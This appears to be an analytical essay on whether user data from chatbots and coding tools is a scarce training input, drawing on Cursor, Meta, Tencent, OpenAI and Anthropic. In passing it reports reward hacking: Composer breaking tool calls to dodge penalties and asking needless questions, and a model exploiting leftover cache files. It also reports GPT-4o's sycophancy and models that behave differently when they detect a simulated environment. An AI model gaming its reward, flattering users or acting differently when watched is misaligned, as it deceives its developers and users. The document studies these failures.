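Realistic tasks and graders that models can't cheat are expensive to build, but people who use AI products supply rough versions of both for free. So far, there is only weak evidence that companies with more users have clearly better models, or that training on chat logs brings large gains. We would expect both if user data were the scarcest input, though several factors could be masking a larger effect.

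### A year of messages

There is no shortage of user data by volume. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and outside economists, counted 2,627 million messages a day from consumer accounts in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. OpenAI doesn't publish their average length. If it is 100 tokens, or about 75 words, a year at the June 2025 rate comes to:

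2,627 million × 365 × 100 tokens = 96 trillion tokens

That is about as much as all the distinct, usable public text that Villalobos and colleagues based their estimate on, and nearly three times what DeepSeek trained on. Even at 30 tokens a message, the total would be 29 trillion tokens. These figures exclude the model's replies, which a developer could generate without any users.

OpenAI couldn't train on all of this. Some users opt out or delete their chats, many ask the same questions, and much of what they paste in already exists elsewhere. But the supply is growing. In more recent data, OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first, and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

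Ratings are probably plentiful too. If users rated one reply in a thousand, ChatGPT would have collected about 74 million ratings in four weeks. For comparison, Reflection's Beam model made just over 100 million attempts at tasks in its four weeks of RL.

If user data helps little, it must be because models learn little from the typical message. Chatterji and colleagues classified nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations as practical guidance, seeking information, or writing. The web already covers these subjects well, and they describe information-seeking as a close substitute for web search. Only 4.2% of messages concerned programming.

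Chats also rarely record what happened after the user got help. For example, someone who asks for help writing to a landlord about a broken boiler seldom returns to say whether the landlord fixed it.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic offers something close to a natural experiment, because until the autumn of 2025 it trained on only a small part of its users' chats. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), in the version that took effect that December, promised not to train on what users typed or what Claude answered, with three exceptions:

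- Anthropic could use conversations flagged for safety review to get better at detecting breaches of its rules, including by training models for its safety team.
- It could use material that users had explicitly reported, for example through its feedback buttons. One click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down stored the whole conversation.
- It could use the chats of people who had explicitly opted in.

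Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) also describes the exception for ratings and notes that users saw a dialog box about it when they gave feedback.

Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* of June 2024 contained the same promise and exceptions. But a table in the policy listed training models on "de-identified data" from inputs and outputs among the company's legitimate interests. The table may describe only data that fell under the exceptions, but the wording is not entirely clear.

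In its documentation for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic lists data from users who had opted in as one of the training sources. So these models did learn from users, but only from those who had volunteered their chats or reported something.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, published on 28 August 2025, changed the policy by asking people on its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether the company could train on their new and resumed chats, including coding sessions in Claude Code. Existing users had until 8 October to decide. If a user agreed, Anthropic would keep their data for five years instead of 30 days. The change did not apply to business, government or education customers, or to developers who use Claude through its API.

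Anthropic presented this change as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may now use the chats of anyone who leaves the setting on. Wheeler works for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Even after a user opts out, Anthropic may still use conversations that the user reports or that the company reviews for safety.

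Anthropic was already competitive before the change. At its release, Claude Opus 4 solved 72.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 69.1% for OpenAI's o3. Yet ChatGPT had more than ten times as many visitors as Claude in April 2025, according to estimates that Chatterji and colleagues cite. A developer could therefore build a leading model, at least for coding, without training on most of its users' chats and with far fewer users than its main rival.

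This shows that mass chat data wasn't necessary, though it may still have been useful. Anthropic said the new data would help its models with coding, analysis and reasoning, and it accepted some bad publicity to get it. But chats cost almost nothing to collect once a product exists, so even a small benefit could justify asking for them, and a company's eagerness to get them is weak evidence of their value.

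We can't tell from the record whether Claude improved faster after October 2025. Even if it did, the extra progress could have come from Anthropic's spending on compute, which was growing about fourfold a year, or from the RL environments it was buying over the same period.

### Developers with many users and few

Most large American developers were already training on users' chats. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that all six appeared to do so by default. They say they used policies in force in May 2025, but their finding about Anthropic matches only the terms announced that August.

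European law now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which allows a rough comparison. The table draws on OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and DeepSeek's model card (2026) for its V4 models. The last two rows come from Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*.

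| Developer and model | Disclosed use of user data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | May use ChatGPT and Codex interactions, subject to users' settings |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Chats and coding sessions where users allow it, reported feedback, and possibly employees' use of internal models |
| DeepSeek, V4 | A small portion of the question-and-answer pairs used after pretraining may draw on user input |
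| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes |
| Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3, three open models | No |

DeepSeek has competed with OpenAI while apparently relying very little on user data. Its R1 model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on maths and coding tests in January 2025, and its chatbot became widely popular only after that. DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models, and it doesn't see how people use copies on their own machines.

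Other companies show that having many users doesn't guarantee a good model. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, by Abbott and Marar, reports that GPT-4 had a commanding lead over Google's and Meta's models in September 2023. Both companies had far more users than OpenAI across their other products, and Meta trained partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts. By November 2024, seventeen developers had surpassed GPT-4 despite OpenAI's early lead in chatbot users, although OpenAI had also released better models by then.

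A new company can also assemble a very large training set without a popular chatbot. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Thinking Machines trained Inkling, its first open-weight model, on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. This is further evidence that the volume of data isn't the obstacle, but we can't infer from it how much better Inkling would have been with corrections from millions of users.

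All of these comparisons mix user data with other causes, which can make it look more or less important than it is. Companies with many users can usually afford more compute, which should make their models better even if the users' chats contribute nothing. When a smaller developer keeps up despite having less compute as well as fewer users, user data looks even less important. But some small developers may do so well because they have exceptional researchers, who can make up for missing data.

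Distillation can make the benefit of user data harder to see, because a model can learn from the outputs of another model that user feedback improved. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models quotes DeepSeek as saying that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said its base model might have learned from them indirectly, though it hadn't deliberately included synthetic OpenAI data in the final phase of pretraining. If feedback from ChatGPT's users improved those answers, DeepSeek may have benefited from people who had never used its products.

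What developers don't disclose is harder to account for. Maynard points out that the European summaries record whether a developer used a kind of data but not how much, so a company that trained on a thousand chats ticks the same box as one that trained on a billion. Maynard adds that nobody audits the answers. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found 80 summaries but none for another 46 models that the lab thinks needed one. The lab gave the summaries for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4 a D+ each for usefulness.

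### Experiments on chat logs

Comparing a model trained on user feedback with one trained without it avoids most of these problems. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses WildChat and LMSYS, two public collections of real conversations between people and chatbots. Asking users for ratings interrupts them, so the researchers looked for feedback in users' replies to the chatbot.

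Such a message has a polarity (the user is pleased or displeased) and often some content. "That's wrong" shows only that the answer failed, while "I meant the 2019 edition" also shows how to fix it. The experiment tested whether training on both the polarity and the content produced a better model than training on the polarity alone.

Using the content of users' feedback helped on MTBench, a set of short questions that researchers wrote for testing chatbots, but not on WildBench, whose longer and more complex questions come from real users. This is discouraging because feedback from real users ought to help most with real requests. One possible reason is that people often complain when their own request was unclear. A model that learns from these complaints may learn to guess what one person meant, which won't help with the next person's request.

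Meta's researchers got better results from WildChat in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. One method rewrote poor answers in line with users' corrections. The other used a reward model to score new answers based on information about the user from earlier conversations. Both methods beat the comparison models at personalisation and at following instructions, and similar feedback also raised scores on reasoning tests.

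The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Meta's gains were in personalisation, where the user is the best judge of matters such as whether an explanation should be brief or detailed. WildBench measures how good answers are by general standards, which a strong model or a paid expert can often judge as well as the user can. If this explanation is right, user data should help more with personal preferences than with raw ability. Both studies also used public logs, which are tiny next to what OpenAI holds, so neither could measure the effect of a thousand times as much data.

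*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users supply information that a language model can't. In some cases they certainly do. A user may know that a program crashed on their own computer, or that their manager hated the proposed slides, and no judge can learn either fact from the answer alone. But a developer benefits only if users report such facts often and honestly enough for a model to learn from them in training.

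### How ratings helped to produce a flatterer

An April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users shows what can go wrong when a developer trains on ratings at scale. OpenAI normally combines several reward signals during RL, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. This update added users' ratings to the signals, changed the model's memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

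A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest:

honest answer: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w = 0.8 − 0.3w
flattering answer: 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two are equal when w is one-third. Training favours honesty below that weight, where the ratings do no visible harm, but favours flattery slightly above it. The numbers are invented, but they show why a signal that seems harmless in one mixture can change a model's behaviour in another.

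User data then misled OpenAI a second time. Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of those it used for launch decisions measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users over the experts and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

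OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, after watching how people used the model and what they said about it, the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Users' ratings had helped to cause the fault, but real use also exposed it after the company's own tests had missed it. Users may be more valuable for finding faults than for scoring answers, and a company doesn't need hundreds of millions of users to find a fault this common.

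OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a better target, but a developer has to wait weeks or months to learn whether people were satisfied. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The company still describes the ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

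### What search engines learned from clicks

Search engines have been learning from users for longer than language models have. When many people who type the same query skip the first result and click on the third, the search engine can move the third up. This can create what economists call a data network effect, in which more users produce more data, which improves the product and attracts still more users.

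*Search Engines and Data Retention* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) found little evidence that search results became less accurate when search engines, under pressure from regulators, kept records of past searches for less time. This suggests that a large store of old records is worth less than people often suppose. It is weaker evidence about how much the number of current users matters, because old searches are probably the least useful part of the data.

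Schaefer and Sapi found a clearer benefit from user data in Yahoo's search logs. Results for a query improved as more people searched for it, and they improved faster when Yahoo knew more about those people's earlier searches. A US federal court also concluded in 2024 that Google's much greater volume of searches helped it improve its results. A year later, the court ordered Google to share some of its data with competitors.

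Simple statistics can reconcile these findings. Suppose a company wants to know which of two answers people prefer, and opinion is almost evenly divided. With n independent ratings, the standard error of the measured share is √(0.25/n):

| Ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 percentage points |
| 100 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 |

Extra users help mainly with unusual requests. Having ten times as many users might cut the error on a rare request from 15.8 points to 5, which will often change a decision, but on a common request it might cut the error from 0.5 points to 0.16, which rarely will. Extra users don't reduce a bias that most users share, so a hundred times as many ratings wouldn't have stopped GPT-4o from flattering users.

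Two differences suggest that an extra user's data helps a chatbot less than it helps a search engine. First, a click is fairly direct evidence about which existing page a search engine should show next time, whereas a thumbs-down on a chatbot's newly written answer doesn't identify which sentence was wrong. Second, language models generalise from one request to similar ones, so they depend less than search engines do on seeing each rare request many times.

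Long tasks may reverse this, because a person who spends an hour directing an agent reveals far more than someone who clicks on a link. Search engines had no comparable data to learn from.

### Whether more users lead to more users

Abbott and Marar argue that data isn't a barrier to entry in AI. They write for the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours light regulation, and are answering regulators who fear that a few companies will use exclusive data to shut out rivals. They see data as a capital cost like any other, and say new companies can raise money, license collections, collect public pages or generate synthetic text. They also say that having the right data for a purpose matters more than having a lot of it. But their definition of a barrier is narrow. It includes an entry cost only if that cost leaves consumers worse off than some remedy would, so user data could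 give a company a real advantage without counting as a barrier.

The market figures they cite are more informative than the definition. People evidently didn't leave ChatGPT as soon as good alternatives appeared. In December 2025, ChatGPT had 61.3% of chatbot use, and Microsoft's Copilot, which also runs on OpenAI's models, had 12.6%. Their combined share had fallen by less than a percentage point in three months, although seventeen developers had surpassed GPT-4 more than a year earlier.

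A data network effect needs both halves of the loop to be strong. Let a be the percentage by which a model improves when it gains 1% more users, and b the percentage by which its users increase when it improves by 1%. After the loop has run its course, an initial gain in users becomes:

total gain = initial gain / (1 − a × b)

If a is 0.05 and b is 2, a company that wins 10% more users ends up with 11.1% more. The advantage grows without limit only if a × b reaches 1. Nobody has measured either number for chatbots, but rivals with few users caught up quickly, which suggests that a is small. ChatGPT's steady share suggests that b isn't very large.

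### Why coding may be different

The loop could be much stronger in coding than it is on average across all chats. Programmers bring hard problems, and they often reveal within the same session whether the model succeeded, by keeping or deleting the code, running the tests, or asking for another attempt. Patel's argument that the best model attracts the most demanding work applies well here, because a programmer with a difficult bug has good reason to choose the strongest tool.

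Developers act as though they believe this. Anthropic put coding first among the skills it hoped to improve with the new data, and its announcement specifically covered Claude Code. OpenAI's training summary names its coding product, Codex, alongside ChatGPT. Neither company has published a comparison of models trained with and without these sessions, so this is evidence only that they expect the data to help.

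Although Anthropic had only a tenth of OpenAI's visitors, it may have had nearly as many programming messages. ChatGPT received about 110 million programming messages a day in June 2025, or 4.2% of its total. Chatterji and colleagues cite research in which programming made up 33% of work-related Claude conversations. If Claude's users sent a tenth as many messages as ChatGPT's, and a third concerned programming, that would be about 87 million a day. This estimate is probably too high, because the 33% applies only to work. Anthropic couldn't train on most of its programming messages before the policy change, so they don't explain its earlier success, but they could help to explain some of its later progress.

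A developer may not need many outside customers to run this loop. According to Anthropic's training summary, the company may use data from employees working with unreleased models. Its engineers write software all day, can explain what went wrong, and have no reason to keep their code from the company. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create data that represents real office work. Both groups can partly substitute for customers, but a company's own engineers will never see most of the software that other people maintain.

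The strongest support for the loop comes from Cursor, which has trained models directly on how programmers respond to its product. Its results are better evidence than any comparison between companies, because Cursor could test an updated model against the previous one on the same user base.

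## What training on live user behaviour has achieved

Two of Cursor's models have learned from programmers at work. Tab suggests the next edit while someone types, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole requests, such as fixing a bug. The feedback for both models comes from whether programmers keep or discard the code, so programmers don't have to fill in a rating. SpaceX has since bought Cursor for $60 billion and renamed the tool Grok Build, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. Cursor published its results for both models before the sale.

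### Teaching Tab when to stay silent

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the model can offer a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Bad suggestions are distracting, so the model should show nothing when even an expert coder couldn't guess what the programmer will do next.

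One solution is a separate filter. In 2022, GitHub's Copilot used a small statistical model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead used RL to change Tab itself. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and silence scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, then:

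expected reward for suggesting = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted scores 0.15 on average, which is better than silence, but one with a 10% chance scores −0.15, which is worse. Training makes the higher-scoring choice more likely, so the model learns to suggest only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. It is never given this chance as a number and has to learn from users' reactions which suggestions they are likely to accept.

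Cursor, rather than its users, chose the 25% threshold. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, rewards of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection give an expected reward of p − t, which is positive only when p is above t. A company that wanted a threshold of 40% would therefore use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other parts of the code.

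The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Cursor doesn't publish the acceptance rate itself, but *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports a rate of about 30% for the programming tools made by JetBrains. If Tab started at 30%, the change would look like this:

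| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 79 |
| Accepted | 30 | 30 |
| Rejected | 70 | 49 |

Users would get the same amount of help with 30% fewer unwanted interruptions. That improves the product, but it is little evidence that Tab got better at writing code. A good filter might have achieved much of this improvement. The JetBrains paper estimates that JetBrains' tools could in theory skip two-thirds of requests to the model without making the product worse for users. Cursor hasn't published a comparison between its method and a filter.

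### Why live training needs frequent releases

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, a standard RL method that estimates how to change the weights from the model's own behaviour:

direction of change = average of (reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken)

The average has to cover actions that the current model takes, but after an update the stored records cover only the previous model's actions. If the old version never offered to rename a variable throughout a file and the new one often does, the old records contain no reactions to that offer. Cursor therefore has to release the new version and see what users do. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

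*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. To test how much fresh data matters, Meta trained two copies of one model with the same kind of RL, one on recent conversations and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the copy trained on recent conversations did 10.6% better on engagement depth (how much people use the characters, among those who use them at all) and 1.6% better on breadth (how regularly people use them).

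Both copies wrote new replies during training, so only the age of the conversations differed. Old conversations apparently lose some of their value even when the model writes new replies to them. A large archive would then give a company less of an advantage than one would expect from its size, much as Chiou and Tucker found with old search records.

### A new version of Composer every five hours

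Composer's live training works on a larger scale. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction between users and the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and calculates new weights. It then tests the updated model, including on its private benchmark, to catch any serious decline, and releases the update if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several versions in a day.

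Cursor keeps the details of its rewards secret, but an open project, *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), shows one way to infer a reward from a conversation. A judge model reads the user's next message several times, each time scoring the agent's last action +1, −1 or 0, and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the message contains a correction, such as a complaint that the agent should have checked a file first, the judge also writes a short hint. The system then trains the agent to act as it would have if it had seen the hint. The agent learned users' preferences in about 10 sessions, but the users were simulated, so the result doesn't show how clear real users' messages are.

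Cursor A/B tested versions of Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users. With live training, Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often, and response delay fell by 10.3%.

These gains are small if Cursor is reporting relative changes. A complaint rate of 10%, for example, would fall to about 9.7%, or three fewer complaints per thousand answers. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates or margins of error. Small gains could still add up over many cycles, but the published figures don't show how long the improvement continued.

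The results also provide little evidence about general capability. A model can raise the share of its edits that survive by attempting easier ones, and faster answers may put users in a better mood. The tests before each release are meant to detect damage, and Cursor reports no benchmark gain from the live training. A better measure would be whether Composer can now fix bugs it previously couldn't.

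Most of Composer's ability probably comes from simulated tasks. Cursor made Composer 1.5 by scaling up RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model, and this training used more compute than the pretraining had. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* emphasises harder environments, written hints at the points where the model went wrong, and 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 had. It doesn't mention live feedback.

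### Why live users can't replace simulated tasks

In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer's research lead, Federico Cassano, explains that live training can only improve a model that is already good, because users won't give feedback on one that is too poor to use. Simulation is better suited to wild experiments, since a failure there wastes some computing time rather than a customer's time.

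The other problem is that a user normally sees only one attempt. GRPO has nothing to compare it with, so a failure on an easy request looks the same as a failure on a hard one. Differences in difficulty average out only over a very large number of requests, which helps explain why Cursor needs so much data for each update. Cassano adds that the live method leaves many chips idle while Cursor waits for users to respond.

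Live training exposes models to real conditions and real users, which adding more simulated tasks can't easily do. According to Cassano, models sometimes detect that an environment is simulated and try tricks there that they wouldn't use in production. Jackson and colleagues say a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. When a user changes their mind or makes a vague request, the live system records what they wanted next.

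### How Composer gamed its reward

Live training produced two kinds of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score.

The arithmetic resembles Tab's. If success scores 1 and failure scores −1, an honest attempt with probability p of success earns 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. A discarded example has the same effect as a score of 0, so breaking the tool call is the better choice on every request that hard. Cursor deliberately gave Tab a zero-score option because showing nothing is often right while someone is typing, but a user who asks for a bug fix still needs one. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures, so giving up no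 longer scored better than trying.

The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Some questions are useful, since a vague request can lead an agent to change the wrong file. But the reward never made asking another question a worse choice than editing, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised.

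Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users want their work done, whereas a simulated benchmark just records a higher score. This is true of faults that annoy users immediately, but less so of faults they enjoy. OpenAI, for example, found that users' ratings had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Cursor says it caught even the needless questions through its monitoring, not through users' complaints.

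Models can also exploit shortcuts in simulated training. Cursor found that Composer 2.5 had recovered details of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. In another task, the model decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party API, the set of commands that outside software offers to other programs. Both tricks depend on clues left in the environment. Real requests have no hidden answer to find, so in live training the model gained more by avoiding blame.

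Training with simulated users can also lead a model to ask needless questions. Reflection trained its Beam model partly with simulated users who held back information, and the model began asking follow-up questions on tasks that didn't need them too. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection added two graders that penalised common ways of gaming the reward, and the questions became less frequent. Reflection set the strength of each penalty by checking the grader against human labels.

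Training on user data therefore still requires reward design. More users wouldn't have corrected either of Composer's faults, because every discarded tool call taught the model the same wrong behaviour. Someone at Cursor had to work out what the reward was encouraging and change the reward.

### Other products that learn from use

The Chinese company Tencent has reported a larger gain than Cursor's, using a different method. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for improving a code-completion tool with over 10,000 daily users at Tencent's cloud business. When the tool makes a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor. Once the programmer has moved on, it treats whatever code is now between them as the correct answer. Another model trims this code to the length of a sensible suggestion, and automatic checks remove faulty code and passwords.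 The team then fine-tunes the completion model to predict the result.

This method uses people's work as demonstrations, whereas Cursor uses their reactions to grade its suggestions. A demonstration contains more information because it shows the right code, not only that a suggestion was wrong. But demonstrations also record bad habits, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a programmer's final code may be a temporary workaround.

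Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside Tencent it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model hadn't just learned the habits of the company's staff. A model can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions, as Tab did, but the tool's share of all code written also rose, from 36.1% to 40.6% for outside users. This is better evidence than Cursor's that the suggestions improved.

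The main training set contained only 50,000 examples. The tool received about 2.7 million requests a day, at 273 per user, so the examples amounted to less than 2% of one day's traffic. A company apparently doesn't need Cursor's 400 million daily requests to benefit from training on its users' behaviour. Scores did rise in a separate test on Python code when the team increased the examples from 30,000 to 200,000, but that test measured similarity to real code, not whether users accepted the suggestions. When the right answer in too many examples was to suggest nothing, the model became overcautious, so the team settled on about one such example for every ten with code.

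Meta's results are for entertainment and companionship, where there is no correct answer to check. Seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch raised engagement in week-long A/B tests, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. But Nie and colleagues found users' reactions, such as emojis and thumbs-up, too noisy even after heavy filtering, so they relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators. They used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help choose training examples.

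The eighth version shows how this can fail. The team's reward model, trained on user conversations, preferred its replies to the old version's an unusually high 70.7% of the time. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, preferred them only 43.7% of the time, and engagement depth among real users fell by 2.9%. The version had learned to score well on the first reward model, and its heavy use of emojis was one visible symptom. Meta now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning.

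Engagement is also a poor proxy for capability. The last version of Meta's model before its public launch scored 50.5% on a maths benchmark, compared with 68.0% for the general-purpose Llama model it started from. Live traffic after the launch can't have caused that drop, but the comparison shows that a model can become more engaging while getting worse at maths.

In customer support, even the professionals' replies can also be unreliable. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) examined 2,760 recorded replies from support staff and found that only 54.8% had no unresolved claims or questions. Rewarding an agent for repeating everything in such replies would teach it to make claims it can't support. The paper's method rewards only claims that the agent's own records confirm, which produced better-grounded answers than imitating cleaned-up replies did.

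### Whether live data beats simulation

None of these projects compared training on live users with an equal amount of simulated training. Cursor and Meta compared their updated models with earlier ones. Tencent compared its model with one fine-tuned on a fixed collection of human data, and its engineers kept improving their filters during the five months. All three comparisons suggest that learning from use helps, but they don't show whether the same effort spent on better simulations would have helped more.

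The team behind the training software RLinf wanted to reproduce the live training of Cursor's Tab but had too few users, so it used a DeepSeek model to score the suggestions instead. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that a model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, overtaking a related model with 32 billion weights but without this training. The DeepSeek model provided both the rewards and the final scores, so some of the gain may come from fitting its scoring rather than from better suggestions. A developer can still get a strong training signal for code completion without any users, but would need a live test to find out whether programmers agreed with the scores.

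Simulated users may also become more realistic. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes training a model to play the user, then letting an agent practise on it through whole conversations. The simulator can hold many conversations about the same task, which makes GRPO possible again. It also generates the imagined user's thoughts, which the system turns into coaching notes for the agent. As Reed pointed out about simulations generally, the agent learns to satisfy the simulator's version of a user.

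Cursor's data has since gone into a general-purpose model, Grok 4.5, which Cursor developed jointly with SpaceXAI. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the training data included trillions of tokens recording how people and agents work with code. Cursor's users therefore provide text on the scale of pretraining as well as grades for a model's output. But Cursor didn't publish results for a version trained without those tokens, and Grok 4.5 also trained on difficult new environments built by teams of AI agents.

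Cursor already had one of the richest collections of programming sessions anywhere, and it said that joining SpaceX would give it the computing power to build stronger models (Cursor, 2026). This is only weak evidence that Cursor was shorter of compute than of user data, because a company explaining its sale will naturally praise what the buyer brings.

Cursor could test how much live user data matters by training three copies of one Composer model, the first on live users, the second on simulated tasks and the third with simulated users, and spending the same amount on each. It would then give all three to randomly chosen customers and test them on difficult bugs that none had seen. If the live-trained copy did best with customers but not on the bugs, its advantage would probably be a better understanding of what people want. If it did best on both, user data would be worth considerably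 more than the published results suggest.

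## Whether user data becomes scarce as reinforcement learning reaches more tasks

User data is a weak constraint at present, mainly because developers have good substitutes. Programs can grade most maths and coding tasks, and developers can build those tasks from plenty of published problems. Neither substitute works as well for jobs that clients and colleagues judge, such as writing a consultant's report or planning an office move. As reinforcement learning spreads to such work, users of AI products could become the cheapest source of realistic tasks and sometimes the only reliable graders.

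### Why users could become the cheapest graders

Suppose an expert who charges $100 an hour needs two hours to assess a consultant's report. If a developer training with GRPO has the expert assess all 64 attempts at one report, the grading costs $12,800, about 27 times the $480 of computing that Erdil and colleagues projected for a group of that size. A customer who has ordered a report will read it anyway, so the developer gets a realistic task and a verdict for almost nothing. But the customer judges only one attempt, so the developer needs many customers to learn as much.

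Customers may also know things that an expert doesn't. An expert can check the figures in a report that recommends closing a warehouse, but may not know that the company promised the staff there two more years of work.

Customers are poor judges of other jobs. Someone who asks an agent for a tax return can tell whether it is easy to follow, but may not find out that it was wrong until the tax authority writes to them. In tax, medicine and much of law, the useful data is the eventual outcome, which the developer sees only if the customer reports it or the agent is still working for them. Users are therefore most valuable as graders when the work is meant to suit a particular person or organisation.

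Free verdicts are not scarce as long as customers produce more of them than a developer can use. They could become scarce if tasks get longer, because each customer would then give fewer verdicts, or if the most useful customers refuse to share theirs.

### Fewer verdicts on longer tasks

Most users of Cursor's Composer agent react within an hour of when it suggests an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours at a time, which would make feedback "less frequent but also crisper" because the user would judge a finished result. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, expects a similar change in office work. In a memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, he describes agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

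Suppose a programmer judges a short edit every six minutes, giving 80 verdicts in an eight-hour day, but judges only one day-long task a day. Suppose also that a developer needs 100,000 verdicts to update its model.

| Users | Verdicts a day, short edits | Updates this allows | Verdicts a day, day-long tasks | Updates this allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800,000 | 8 a day | 10,000 | 1 every 10 working days |
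| 1,000,000 | 80 million | 800 a day | 1 million | 10 a day |

Composer's training cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can't make more than about five updates a day. With short edits, the smaller company in the table already has more verdicts than it could use at that speed, and the larger company gains little from having 100 times as many users. With day-long tasks, the smaller company can update its model only about 26 times a year, while the larger one can still update daily. The number of users can therefore start to matter as tasks get longer, even if each user is as useful as before.

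The crispness of the feedback could cancel this effect. Suppose a reaction to a short edit correctly reflects its quality 60% of the time, and a verdict on a day's work does so 90% of the time. If p is the share of correct verdicts, the number needed to tell which of two behaviours is better is roughly proportional to 1/(2p − 1)²:

short edits: 1/(2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 25
day-long tasks: 1/(2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 1.6

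One verdict on a day's work would then be worth about 16 verdicts on short edits. The smaller company would need about 6,250 verdicts per update and could collect them in a day. If verdicts on a day's work were right only 70% of the time, it would need 25,000, which would take two and a half days to collect. Nobody has published these percentages. A verdict on a day's work also doesn't show which decision was a mistake, unless the user explains.

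User data would run short first in small occupations. A product with a million users might have only 1,000 actuaries. If each gave one verdict a day, collecting 100,000 verdicts would take 100 working days, and collecting 6,250 would take about six. Programming has so many users that it may be the last field in which a large developer runs short.

### Substitutes for real users

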